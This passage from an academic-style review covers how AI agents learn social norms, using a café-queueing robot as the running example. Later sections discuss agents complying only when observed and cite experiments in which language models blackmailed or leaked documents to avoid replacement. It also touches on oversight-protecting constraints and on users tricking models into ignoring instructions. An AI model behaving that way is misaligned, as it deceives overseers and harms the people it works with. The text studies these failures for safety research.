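| They enjoy the chance to chat | −0.1 | About 0 | Pushes in, gaining 3 |

All three groups of customers behave identically, but the robot's behaviour depends on which explanation the designer assumes, because the robot has its own penalty for time.

Learning a reward is even harder when the demonstrators behave differently from one another. Koev trained a learner on equal numbers of selfish, considerate and self-sacrificing simulated drivers. The learner had to explain all three styles with a single reward, and on a small grid it settled on one that suited only the self-sacrificing drivers. It learned to stop before the junction and never cross, even when there was no traffic.

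### Ways to tell them apart

Recording customers in more varied situations can help, but only if the designer chooses them well. Rush hour would be a poor choice, because if every step of waiting took another 0.1 points from customers, the share who queue would fall to about 49% in all three rows of the table. An empty café with two coffee machines, one 30 steps slower, would be more useful, because the queueing norm does not apply when nobody is waiting. About 5% of customers who dislike waiting would use the slower machine, compared with half of those who don't mind and 95% of those who enjoy it. The designer could then work out *v*, and from that *c*.

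Even a good estimate of *c* does not prove that there is a norm. People may avoid pushing in because they are shy. Malle and colleagues mention learners that count how many people behave in a certain way, which helps to separate common norms from individual quirks. But a behavior can also be common because many people share a preference, such as taking milk in their coffee.

A more direct method is to ask people to judge proposed actions. In Malle and colleagues' proposed Norm Learning Game, an AI system starts with a list of norms collected from the community. It suggests a sequence of actions for a given situation, and a person tells it what is wrong with them. The system updates its list and tries again, first with text or pictures and later in virtual reality, before anyone puts it into a robot. The café robot could suggest going to the front of the queue when nobody seems to be in a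 hurry. If people reject the suggestion, the queueing norm doesn't depend on whether anyone is in a hurry. Such questions can cover cases that no customer has demonstrated, but they take up people's time and someone has to think of the right ones.

People giving feedback can also judge effectiveness and acceptability separately. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) proposes one channel for saying that an action is ineffective and another for saying that it is unacceptable. The agent would pick the action it expects to be most effective and check it against what it has learned from the second channel. If the action fails, the agent would try the next most effective one. One of the paper's examples is a robot that has to wait in line. With separate channels, a customer could complain that the robot is slow without teaching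 it to push in. Unlike a recording, this feedback is already labelled, provided people use the right channel.

Koev splits the reward into two components. One covers the car's own progress and safety, and the other is positive when the car gives way and negative when it forces others to brake. The designer sets their weights with an angle, as in social value orientation, and the learning algorithm pulls the reward it recovers towards the weighted sum.

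Koev trained four agents on the same mixed demonstrations in a more realistic junction simulator.

| Target | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 0° (selfish) | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° (considerate) | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| 90° (self-sacrificing) | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The target clearly changed how the agents drove. With a 45° target, the car arrived almost twice as often as with no target, but it also collided more. The collision rates are far too high for a real road, but the simulated experts were no safer, colliding at rates of 25% to 29%.

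Koev argues that an explicit angle lets regulators check whether a car's social behaviour matches its design. But the designer has to write both components by hand and choose the angle, which means much of the norm comes from the designer rather than the demonstrations. For a café, someone would again have to define what counts as giving way.

None of these methods uses customers' reactions when someone else pushes in. Those reactions are also evidence, since a person who queues only because they have time to spare has little reason to object.

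## Inferring the norm from how a community reacts

If someone cuts in line at a café and the other customers glare, anyone watching learns something about the rules there. Some researchers, several of whom work with the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, think agents should learn norms this way. In their view, a norm is whatever a community currently sanctions. Because sanctions differ between groups and change over time, they want to build agents that can interpret sanctions, rather than give agents a reward specified in advance. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise derives norms from conventional patterns of sanctioning.

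### Normative competence

Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out this view in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust later actions. The café robot would have to notice a glare, work out that the glare was about the queue rather than its noisy motors, and go to the back.

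The essay builds on a theory by Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which members of a group share a classification of conduct as punishable or not, and punish according to it even when they are not the victims. Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and exclusion. Hadfield and Weingast ask why people take the trouble to punish and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. When members do punish the same things, even selfish members have a reason to comply. A court can announce the classification, but a newcomer to a café has to ask or work it out from what people do and object to.

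In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) illustrates the problem of incomplete contracts with a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes and knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid a dollar a box would walk round the vase because they can imagine what the employer and the neighbours would say. An audience member asked whether developers could extract this knowledge from individuals through human feedback. Hadfield agreed that people carry a model of their community's norms, but replied that an agent also has to keep watching because norms change, giving the example of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

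The Knight First Amendment Institute essay formalizes this as a decision problem in which the agent does not know its normative environment, θ. The environment consists of a classification *C*, which labels each action in each state as permissible or not; a sanctioning scheme σ, which describes how others respond to violations; and an equilibrium policy π*, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The agent's reward combines ordinary payoffs with expected sanctions, and the agent updates its beliefs about θ from feedback. It is ε-competent if, averaged over the possible environments, it earns within ε of an agent that knew θ from the start.

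If the only way to learn a rule is to break it, ε cannot be zero. Suppose half of all cafés have a queueing norm, and pushing in there always brings a sanction of 5 points, while nobody minds it at the rest. A robot that knew which kind of café it was in would earn 6 points per visit where there is a norm and 9 where there isn't. A robot that doesn't know, and will return many times, does best to push in on its first visit to find out. On that visit it earns 4 points instead of 6 if there is a norm and the full 9 if there isn't, so on average it earns 1 point less than the robot that knew. It could avoid that loss by first watching somebody else push in.

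A competent robot may therefore push in to see what happens. The essay adds a separate standard, normative compliance, which it measures by sanction regret. Sanction regret is the discounted number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those of the equilibrium policy, whether or not anyone punishes them. This standard is modeled on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame even if nobody will blame it.

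Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that breaks the law. Otherwise, as machines replace people as business partners, the people who remain would have less reason to comply. At the talk, a questioner worried that humans would lose control of institutions if AI agents became part of them. Hadfield replied that aligning agents with institutions does not mean letting them vote or sit on juries. This answers only part of the worry, because if punishment sustains a norm, agents that punish help decide which norms survive, even if they can't vote.

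### Learning to punish what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced reinforcement learning agents that join in enforcing norms. In one of its two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the larger that colour's share of the field, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries, the other half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent can zap a neighbour with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. If the neighbour is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points.

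Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts from an image whether the group would punish what is going on. The classifier learns from every occasion on which one agent was in range to zap another. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All agents receive the record of these events, as if through gossip or a shared database. Each agent then receives an extra reward Ω:

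$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if it zaps and the classifier predicts disapproval}\\-\beta & \text{if it zaps and the classifier predicts approval}\\0 & \text{if it does not zap}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments β was twice α, so a misplaced zap cost more than a well-placed one earned.

This formula does not reward an agent for complying. Agents comply because the others zap them if they don't. A café robot built this way would earn reward for objecting to queue-jumpers, and would queue only to avoid being objected to.

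Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with the extra reward usually came closer to planting a single colour than groups without it, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They zapped each other about as often as the other groups did, so the gain came from zapping different agents. Groups with the extra reward also earned more in the second game, where they had to settle on one of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

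Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which the classifiers pick up weak patterns from early, random zapping and the extra reward then strengthens those patterns. Some groups ended up enforcing blue berries, which no agent preferred. This is realistic as a model of human society, since people also enforce norms that serve nobody. It also shows designers that an agent can read a community's sanctions perfectly and still learn a bad norm.

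The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue, the group's earnings in the pollution game rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once agents stop doing something, examples of punishment for it disappear and the classifier may stop treating it as wrong. This is a problem for an approach whose main attraction is that agents can keep up with changing norms. The games also make violations unusually easy to see. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and turn grey after eating, whereas a person who jumps the queue in a café looks like any other customer.

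When each classifier learned only from sanctions its own agent had seen, groups still earned more than those without classifiers, but less than when sanctions were public. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, object that real sanctions are often not public, so there are few examples to learn from. Their agents, which run on language models, instead learn which institution a group treats as authoritative and adopt its classification of conduct. In a fruit-harvesting game, agents with an added module for this task identified that institution faster than agents without it, and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. A café robot might similarly learn that customers do what the barista tells them and ignore the sign by the door.

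### Why a pointless rule can help

Enforcement is a skill that agents need to practise. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied this in a simulated world with 24 colours of berry. Eating a berry earns 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every further berry earns only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to learn which one caused the drop.

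A taboo can solve this problem without any agent understanding the poison. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it change colour, though it cannot see the change itself. They can then punish it with a beam.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with no mark | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| A marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode, under three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

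The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They learned to with one taboo, and they avoided it more successfully throughout training with a second, useless taboo. Populations with both taboos also earned significantly more total reward in the third and fourth tenths of training. This advantage later disappeared, perhaps because enforcing the useless taboo still reduced the group's reward.

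The order in which the agents learned helps explain the result. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only then began to avoid forbidden berries. Until punishment is reliable, an agent has little reason to comply. But to punish reliably, an agent has to recognise the mark, approach its target and aim, and it can practise only when another agent breaks a rule. A second taboo provides more violations to practise on. Because the mark is the same for both berries, skill at enforcing the silly rule carries over to the important one.

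The silly rule also seems to have made punishment more stable. Some populations that had only the important rule slipped back into punishing innocent agents, but none with the silly rule did. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify and when there were more players, who see more violations and have less far to go to punish them, though neither trend was perfectly regular. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), a later paper by the same group, again found that the extra taboo improved overall returns. Koster and colleagues stress in their account for Google DeepMind that the result depends on agents having to learn enforcement, which models that treat punishment as a ready-made action leave out.

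Köster and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield that gives a different reason for silly rules. Pointless rules that take little effort give members more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules, which helps them decide whether to stay. If customers in a café object when someone puts a cup on the wrong tray, a newcomer can guess that they will object to queue-jumping too.

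These agents did not discover any norms, however, because the simulation marked the offenders and gave the agents 15 points for punishing them. The experiments therefore show how agents learn to enforce a rule once something else has identified the violations. The café robot would have to identify them itself, and it would get no reward for showing disapproval to the right person.

### Warnings and hints

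Few customers would show disapproval as harshly as a zap does. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tests milder signals alongside sanctions in a simulated pandemic, where 100 agents move between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. Healthy agents have the goal of keeping infected ones out of public places. They can sanction an infected agent by forcing it into quarantine, tell it that it risks quarantine, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. Agents nearby can also learn from these signals.

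The agents learned by Q-learning, with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Dying | −2 |
| Being forced into quarantine | −1 |
| Achieving or missing a personal goal | +1 or −1 |
| Satisfying or violating a norm, internal reward | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Satisfying or violating a norm, external reward | +0.5 or −0.5 |

The agents treat a warning or a hint as a forecast of a sanction, giving a warning 50% of the sanction's weight and a hint 30%. To keep the amount of information equal, Tzeng and colleagues gave agents in every society with signals a 38% chance of receiving one. In one society, every signal was forced quarantine. In the others, agents had a 20% chance of forced quarantine and an 18% chance of a milder signal.

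| Signals | Healthy at the end | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
| Quarantine only | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Quarantine and displays of emotion | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Quarantine and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

The society with hints did best on every measure, but the table does not show that hints work better than warnings. A hint affected an agent in two ways, as an immediate emotional reaction and as a forecast of quarantine, while a warning was only a forecast. It is fairer to compare hints with displays of emotion, which had only the immediate effect. Adding the forecast raised the healthy share from 67% to 98%.

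Much of the improvement probably came from vaccination, which no norm required. The signals were about staying at home when infected, and the society with hints was only a few points ahead on that norm. Tzeng and colleagues say that its agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but it is less clear why hints about staying at home would lead agents to get vaccinated. The simulation assumes that every signal is honest and that agents can interpret it, so it does not address the café robot's problem of working out what a glare means. The designers had also written the norm into the simulation and attached rewards to it, so the agents did not learn it from reactions alone.

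### Inferring the rule from what people do

If customers in the café rarely break norms, the robot may wait a long time before it sees a glare. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) have agents infer norms from ordinary conduct, without any sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests while following a shared set of rules. When people repeatedly act against their apparent interests, a shared rule is a good explanation.

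They call this setting a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm ν is a function that returns 1 if an agent's history violates it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent keeps a probability for each candidate norm, and after seeing someone take action *a* it updates that probability by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu\mid a)\propto P(a\mid\nu)\,P(\nu)$$

To calculate *P*(*a* | ν), the agent works out what each action would be worth to the other person if the norm held, then converts these values into probabilities with the same formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses.

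Suppose the robot starts with a 5% belief in the queueing norm, and a customer walks in. The robot assumes that customers value coffee and time as it does, so queueing is worth 6 points to them and pushing in is worth 9, or 4 if breaking the norm costs them 5. The chance that the customer joins the queue is then

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{4}}\approx0.88\ \text{with the norm,}\qquad\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{9}}\approx0.047\ \text{without it.}$$

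The customer joins the queue. The robot's new belief is

$$\frac{0.88\times0.05}{0.88\times0.05+0.047\times0.95}\approx0.49$$

After a second customer queues the belief is about 0.95, and after a third it is above 0.99.

The answer again depends on what the robot assumes about the customers' wishes. If it assumed that they don't mind waiting, it would expect half of them to queue even without a norm. It would then need to observe nine customers before the belief exceeded 0.95.

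Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method with three experienced agents who followed five norms about harvesting apples, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the real ones, whereas earlier methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real.

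The newcomer wrongly inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others kept the river clean and it never saw them move in those conditions. A robot in a café could easily make a similar mistake, concluding that standing by the window is forbidden because nobody happened to stand there. The newcomer also doubted the farmer's real duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had trouble catching up with the cleaner, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the duty did not exist.

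When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan periodically replaced older agents with newcomers, prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties specific to one role tended to die out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because newcomers had fewer examples to learn from. In another experiment, three agents started with no agreed norms, followed rules they suspected might hold, and took each other's compliance as confirmation. They converged on a shared set of norms that included many silly ones.

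### Is a sanction a cost or evidence?

The robot can treat a glare as a penalty, like the 0.1 points it loses with each step, and learn to avoid whatever causes it. It can also treat the glare as evidence that a norm exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments but point out that sanctions can both show that a norm exists and give agents a reason to follow it.

A violation can strengthen the robot's belief in a norm if others sanction it. Suppose the robot has seen two customers queue, so its belief in a queuing norm is about 0.95, and a third pushes in. On its own, this lowers the belief to about 0.69. But suppose others would glare at a queue-jumper 60% of the time if there were a norm and 5% of the time if there weren't. If they do glare, the belief rises to about 0.96. An agent that treats sanctions only as penalties to itself would learn nothing from a glare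 at someone else. *NormGym* (2026), a test for newcomers to simulated communities, uses both compliance and sanctions as evidence.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' work, the agents' classifiers use everyone's sanctions as evidence of what the group disapproves of, but this affects only whom an agent is rewarded for punishing. When an agent decides whether to comply, it treats being zapped only as a penalty.

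Sanctions seem to influence people both by appealing to self-interest and by conveying the norm. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study by Giulia Andrighetto and colleagues, found that punishment increased cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm. In their simulation of the experiment, the motivation to comply depended on both self-interest and how salient the norm was. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly suggests that most people follow norms from a mixture of instrumental and intrinsic motives.

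The difference matters most when nobody reacts. If pushing in gains 3 points and a sanction takes away 5, a robot that only maximises points will push in whenever the chance of an objection is below 60%, just as it would with a labelling function that missed too many violations. If every customer is absorbed in a phone, it keeps all 3 points. Unless it can tell when people are watching, it may also come to overvalue pushing in, because each unpunished violation raises its estimate of the reward.

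In a norm-augmented Markov game, a robot that has inferred a norm can follow it even when nobody is watching, because it subtracts from its reward the penalty for violating the norm multiplied by its belief that the norm exists. With a penalty of 5 and a belief of 0.95, pushing in is worth 9 − 4.75 = 4.25, so the robot queues. If nobody could have objected, the lack of a glare is equally likely with or without a norm, so the robot's belief stays the same. In the terms of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this robot is compliant, while one that queues only when people are watching can be competent without being compliant.

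Leibo, Vezhnevets, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain norm compliance without a penalty for violations. They model people as completing familiar patterns by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. On this account, a person queues in an unwatched café because that is what one does in cafés, and no reward is needed to explain it.

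A reinforcement learning agent needs a reason to comply with a norm. The robot can infer from evidence that a norm exists, but the evidence doesn't supply the 5-point penalty for breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that designers can often build in the motivation to comply, so motivation is less of a problem with machines than with people. The designer still has to choose how strong that motivation should be. If the café owner doubles the time penalty, 5 points is no longer enough, and the robot would push in even if it were certain that there was a norm against it.

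## The case that a reward can only put a price on breaking a norm

The café robot queues only while pushing in would lose it more reward than waiting. Many drivers likewise slow down for a speed camera only to avoid the fine. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with rewards can't produce any better kind of compliance. According to the paper, such training turns "do not push in" into "pushing in loses 5 points", so an agent will push in when it has enough to gain. The paper is mainly about agents built on language models, but most of the argument applies to any agent that learns its norms from reward.

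### What a norm rules out

Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles someone's email and negotiates a deal for them, but must keep the contents of private messages to itself. Suppose the talks stall, and disclosing one message would close the deal. If the agent treats the norm as a penalty for disclosure, it will weigh that penalty against the value of the deal. An agent that treated confidentiality as a norm would not count the value of the deal as a reason to disclose anything. The idea that norms exclude certain reasons instead of outweighing them draws on work from the 1970s by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Robert Nozick.

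A norm can exclude a reason for an act without forbidding the act absolutely. If a message reveals a threat to somebody's safety, the agent may be right to forward it, because another norm calls for that. The café robot could likewise go to the front of the queue to get water for a customer who has collapsed, but not because its user would like the coffee sooner. A reward adds up all considerations on a single scale, so it can represent how much each one weighs but not that one of them is excluded.

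Norms also cover types of conduct, whereas training scores particular acts. The email norm forbids forwarding, quoting and paraphrasing, as well as forms of disclosure that nobody has thought of yet. Baum and colleagues call the loss of both features "flattening".

### The premises

The argument has seven premises, each of which has a counterpart in the café.

| Premise | In the café |
|---|---|
| Training shapes a policy only through the reward for the behaviour it scores | The robot learns about queueing only from the points it gets on training runs |
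| A reward can teach a norm only as a cost, and agents weigh costs against gains | Pushing in is one of the robot's options, and it costs 5 points |
| Training charges the cost only where somebody or something notices the violation | If the labelling function misses the violation and nobody objects, pushing in is free |
| Training also rewards success at the task, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation brings success | The café is about to close, and the queue is too long |
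| Agents in use mostly act unscored, can tell whether anyone would notice, and face larger gains than in training | The customers are looking at their phones, and the queue is twice as long as in any training run |
| For some norms, no gain to the task should justify a violation | The robot should never take a drink that someone else has paid for |
| To rely on an agent to keep those norms, people need evidence of what it does unnoticed, and they have none | A test run shows how the robot behaves during a test run |

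The first two premises alone imply that a large gain can outweigh a norm, even if someone notices every violation. Together with the next three, they imply that training favours agents that comply only where they would get caught. Baum and colleagues conclude from all seven that compliance with the most important norms should not depend on what the agent chooses.

One objection to the first premise is that developers now give language models written rules to read. Baum and colleagues accept that editing such a rule changes what a model does without retraining, but reply that the way a model responds to rules is a product of the reward. A footnote exempts training on demonstrations, or on documents that explain a norm, because such training puts no price on violations. This is a sizeable exception, because language models learn from a great deal of text before anyone trains them with rewards.

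### When the robot pays

Pushing into the queue takes 10 steps and earns 9 points before any penalty. With a penalty of 5, the robot's choice depends on how long the queue is and how often someone notices.

| Steps needed to queue | Violations noticed | Queueing | Pushing in | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 5 = 4 | Queues |
| 80 | All | 10 − 8 = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 | Pushes in |
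| 40 | Half | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 | Pushes in |

In general, if queueing takes *n* steps, the penalty is *c* and the chance of notice is *p*, the robot queues as long as

$$n<10+10pc$$

With a penalty of 5, the limit is 60 steps if someone notices every violation and 35 if they notice half. The norm is the same in every row of the table, and the people in a long queue have, if anything, more reason to object.

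Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that agents do let gains outweigh norms. The experiment placed 16 language models in simulated companies where they could reach their goals or avoid replacement only by blackmailing someone or leaking documents. Two of the models blackmailed in 96% of runs, even though their reasoning included statements that this was wrong. The scenarios left no harmless way to succeed, so the figure doesn't show how often such behavior occurs in practice. Later models from one developer reportedly never blackmail in this test, after training on documents about their principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. Baum and colleagues reply that the test covers only situations where a violation would be noticed. But their conclusion that gains outweigh norms was supposed to hold in those situations too, and their footnote exempts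 the kind of training that helped.

### Compliance that depends on notice

One robot might always queue, while another queues only when somebody would notice if it didn't. When somebody would notice, both robots queue and earn 6 points. When nobody would notice, the first robot still queues and earns 6, but the second skips the queue and earns 9. If training includes situations where nobody would notice, the second robot earns more. If those situations arise only after training, nobody can tell the two robots apart from their training records.

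The earlier paper, *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), left open which of the two robots training tends to produce. A bias towards simple policies favours the robot that always queues, since it never has to check who is looking. A bias towards reusing existing abilities favours the other robot, because language models can already tell a good deal about their situation. The later paper argues that the outcome depends on the strength of the reward for the task, which it calls "goal pressure".

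Suppose the café closes in 30 steps and the queue takes 40. A robot that follows the norm leaves without queueing and earns nothing. Pushing in earns 9 points if nobody notices and 4 if somebody does, so the penalty would not deter the robot even if somebody always noticed. Baum and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for stopping and handing the decision back. If the robot got 5 points for reporting that the queue was too long, it would do that rather than push in when somebody would notice, but it would still push in when nobody would. It would also give up on every queue of more than 50 steps. Baum and colleagues expect such rewards to make violations rarer but not to end them.

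Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the stronger claim that systems built by optimisation can't respond to norms at all. A norm-responsive system would need boundaries that it never trades against anything else, and an alarm that halts it when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that an optimiser only ever moves to its next-best option. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user earns 101, it will give up accuracy. The weak point is Sarma's assumption that maximising an objective determines everything such a system does. Training uses the reward to adjust a network's weights, but a finished policy network usually computes an action from its input without using the reward.

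### Making the action unavailable

Baum and colleagues want designers to enforce the most important norms outside the trained policy. These include keeping confidences, staying within granted permissions, leaving oversight systems alone, and getting approval before deleting data or moving money. Fixed software between the agent and the world would block forbidden actions. The email agent could write freely to its usual correspondents, but a person would have to approve a message to anyone else before it was sent.

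A café could do the same with numbered tickets. If the till accepts the robot's order only when its number comes up, the robot can't order out of turn, however long the queue is and whether or not anyone is watching. But the robot should train with the tickets in place, or it may do as badly as Neufeld's Pac-Man agents that were blocked only after training.

The tickets work because a till can check a number. Without them, the software would have to recognise a queue, which brings back the problem of the labelling function. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Software can guarantee that an agent won't read a file it has no access to, but it can only approximately enforce a ban on disclosing secrets by paraphrase. They argue that a fixed recogniser is still easier to trust than a policy, since engineers can test it directly and set it to refuse uncertain cases. They also warn that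 pressure to finish a task gives an agent a strong incentive to find the recogniser's mistakes.

They don't propose this treatment for every norm. They accept that a driver in a hurry may sometimes speed and pay the fine, because people are meant to weigh a speed limit against other things. Queueing may be a similar norm. Some customers would forgive a robot that pushed in to avoid an absurdly long wait, and for them a well-chosen price would be good enough.

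### Working out what is permitted

Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the agent work out its own restrictions before it learns the task. The agent watches others who follow the norms. If they all take the same action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory, and if they take different actions, it treats each of those as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. It then learns the task by Q-learning, choosing only among permitted actions.

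They tested this in a simulated supermarket where software monitors 12 norms, including bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. The first task was to fetch a basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the agent had found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to choose. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of its own training and broke no norms. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which lost 50 points per violation, took about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. On the full shopping trip, another ordinary agent committed more than 50 violations in some early episodes.

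Scheutz and Little also compare demonstrations to extract general duties, such as having a basket at some point and later paying for the shopping. An agent with explicit norms can cite them to explain its actions ("I had to pay before leaving"). Scheutz and Little object that agents trained only on reward never form such principles, so they can't reason with them or use them to justify a violation.

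The experiment doesn't fully avoid norm rewards, because the demonstrators were Q-learning agents, and the ones that fetched baskets had learned to do so from the penalty of 50. Scheutz and Little also acknowledge that the learner may treat an efficient habit as a duty. Their method assumes that every action has its intended effect, and an agent that reaches a state no demonstrator has visited has no basis for choosing an action.

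In the café, the rule about differing demonstrators could lead the robot to skip the queue. Suppose one customer waves another to the front, and the robot's state doesn't include the gesture. The robot has now seen people both join the back and walk to the counter from the same state, so it classes both actions as permitted. Q-learning then selects walking to the counter because it is faster.

### Doing what a person like me does

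In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, people complete familiar patterns with something like a language model in the brain, and nothing serves as a reward. They contrast two ways of deciding what to do. Someone who reasons like an economist lists the options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest expected value. Someone guided by appropriateness asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does here. On this theory, the economist's procedure is also a norm that people learn and their profession enforces.

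Leibo and colleagues also treat sanctions differently. A glare adds information to a person's context that makes the conduct less likely from then on, for bystanders as well as the offender. People can hold a norm explicitly, as a rule they remember and could state, or implicitly, after repetition has built it into the network. When the two conflict, people tend to follow the implicit norm, because they can't argue themselves out of a habit they can't put into words.

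They don't deny that incentives affect people, but they claim that pattern completion explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, because it doesn't require specifying a utility function. However, a theory that can explain both deliberate calculation and unthinking habit rules out little, so its simplicity is weak evidence for it.

Language models appeal to designers because they have already learned a lot about what people do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* discusses a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Writing that into a reward looked very hard, but a robot that runs on a language model can simply be told to act as a human janitor would. Such a robot is more likely to fail by failing to stay in that role, as when a user tricks a model into ignoring its instructions.

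This approach challenges the premise that a policy can learn norms only through reward. But it doesn't rule out forbidden actions, as Baum and colleagues want. When Leibo and colleagues add the memory "It is forbidden to eat apples" to their model of a hungry woman, eating the apple becomes less likely but stays possible. A robot that completes patterns of café behaviour will presumably also push into the queue now and then, as people do. And if a developer then trains it with a reward for fast coffee, the argument about prices applies to that training.

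### Raising the penalty

The simplest reply is that a 5-point penalty is too small. Pushing in earns the café robot 9 points before the penalty, and it can always leave without coffee and earn nothing, so a penalty above 9 makes pushing in worse than leaving, however long the queue is. The robot will then wait if queueing takes fewer than 100 steps and go home otherwise.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that if rewards are bounded and the agent starts from a state where it can avoid failure, some finite penalty makes the best policy both safe and as good at the task as safety allows. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, but in practice a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and the smallest one that works is often impossible to compute.

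Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty:

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

Here *R*-max and *R*-min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and *D* is the agent's longest expected time to finish. *C*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of staying out of forbidden states. For a café robot whose trips last up to 40 steps and whose actions always succeed, the formula gives 10.1 × 40 = 404. The robot needs only 9, but the formula covers any task with rewards in the same range. If *C* fell to 0.1, the figure would be 4,040.

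Large penalties slowed learning in a small test world, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. They report that this worked better in simulated navigation than methods with explicit constraints. *The Weakest Link* (2026) applies the same idea to language models and proves that, as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy almost surely satisfies its constraint, provided that some policy can.

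These results answer the claim that a large enough gain will always outweigh a penalty, at least when the designer knows how large the gains can get. That is easy to know in a café. If the robot's user came to value the coffee at 100 points, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 99. But Baum and colleagues are concerned with agents that face stakes nobody foresaw in training.

The replies do less to solve the problem of undetected violations. If people notice half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 18, and if they notice one in a hundred, it has to exceed 900. No penalty is large enough for a violation that nobody notices. Sarma objects instead that even an infinite penalty leaves the agent maximising reward. That is true, but it matters only if people care how the robot comes to behave well, as well as whether it does.

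### Ranking the norm above the task

A designer can also keep the norm out of the summed reward and give it lexicographic priority, as Alcaraz does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that this differs from imposing a large penalty. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward can rank all policies only by a fixed weighting of the objectives, so it cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking.

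Take a clumsy robot that never pushes in but needs 45 steps to queue, and a nimble one that needs 40 but pushes in on one visit in a hundred. The clumsy robot earns 5.5. With a penalty of *c*, the nimble one earns

$$0.99\times6+0.01\times(9-c)=6.03-0.01c$$

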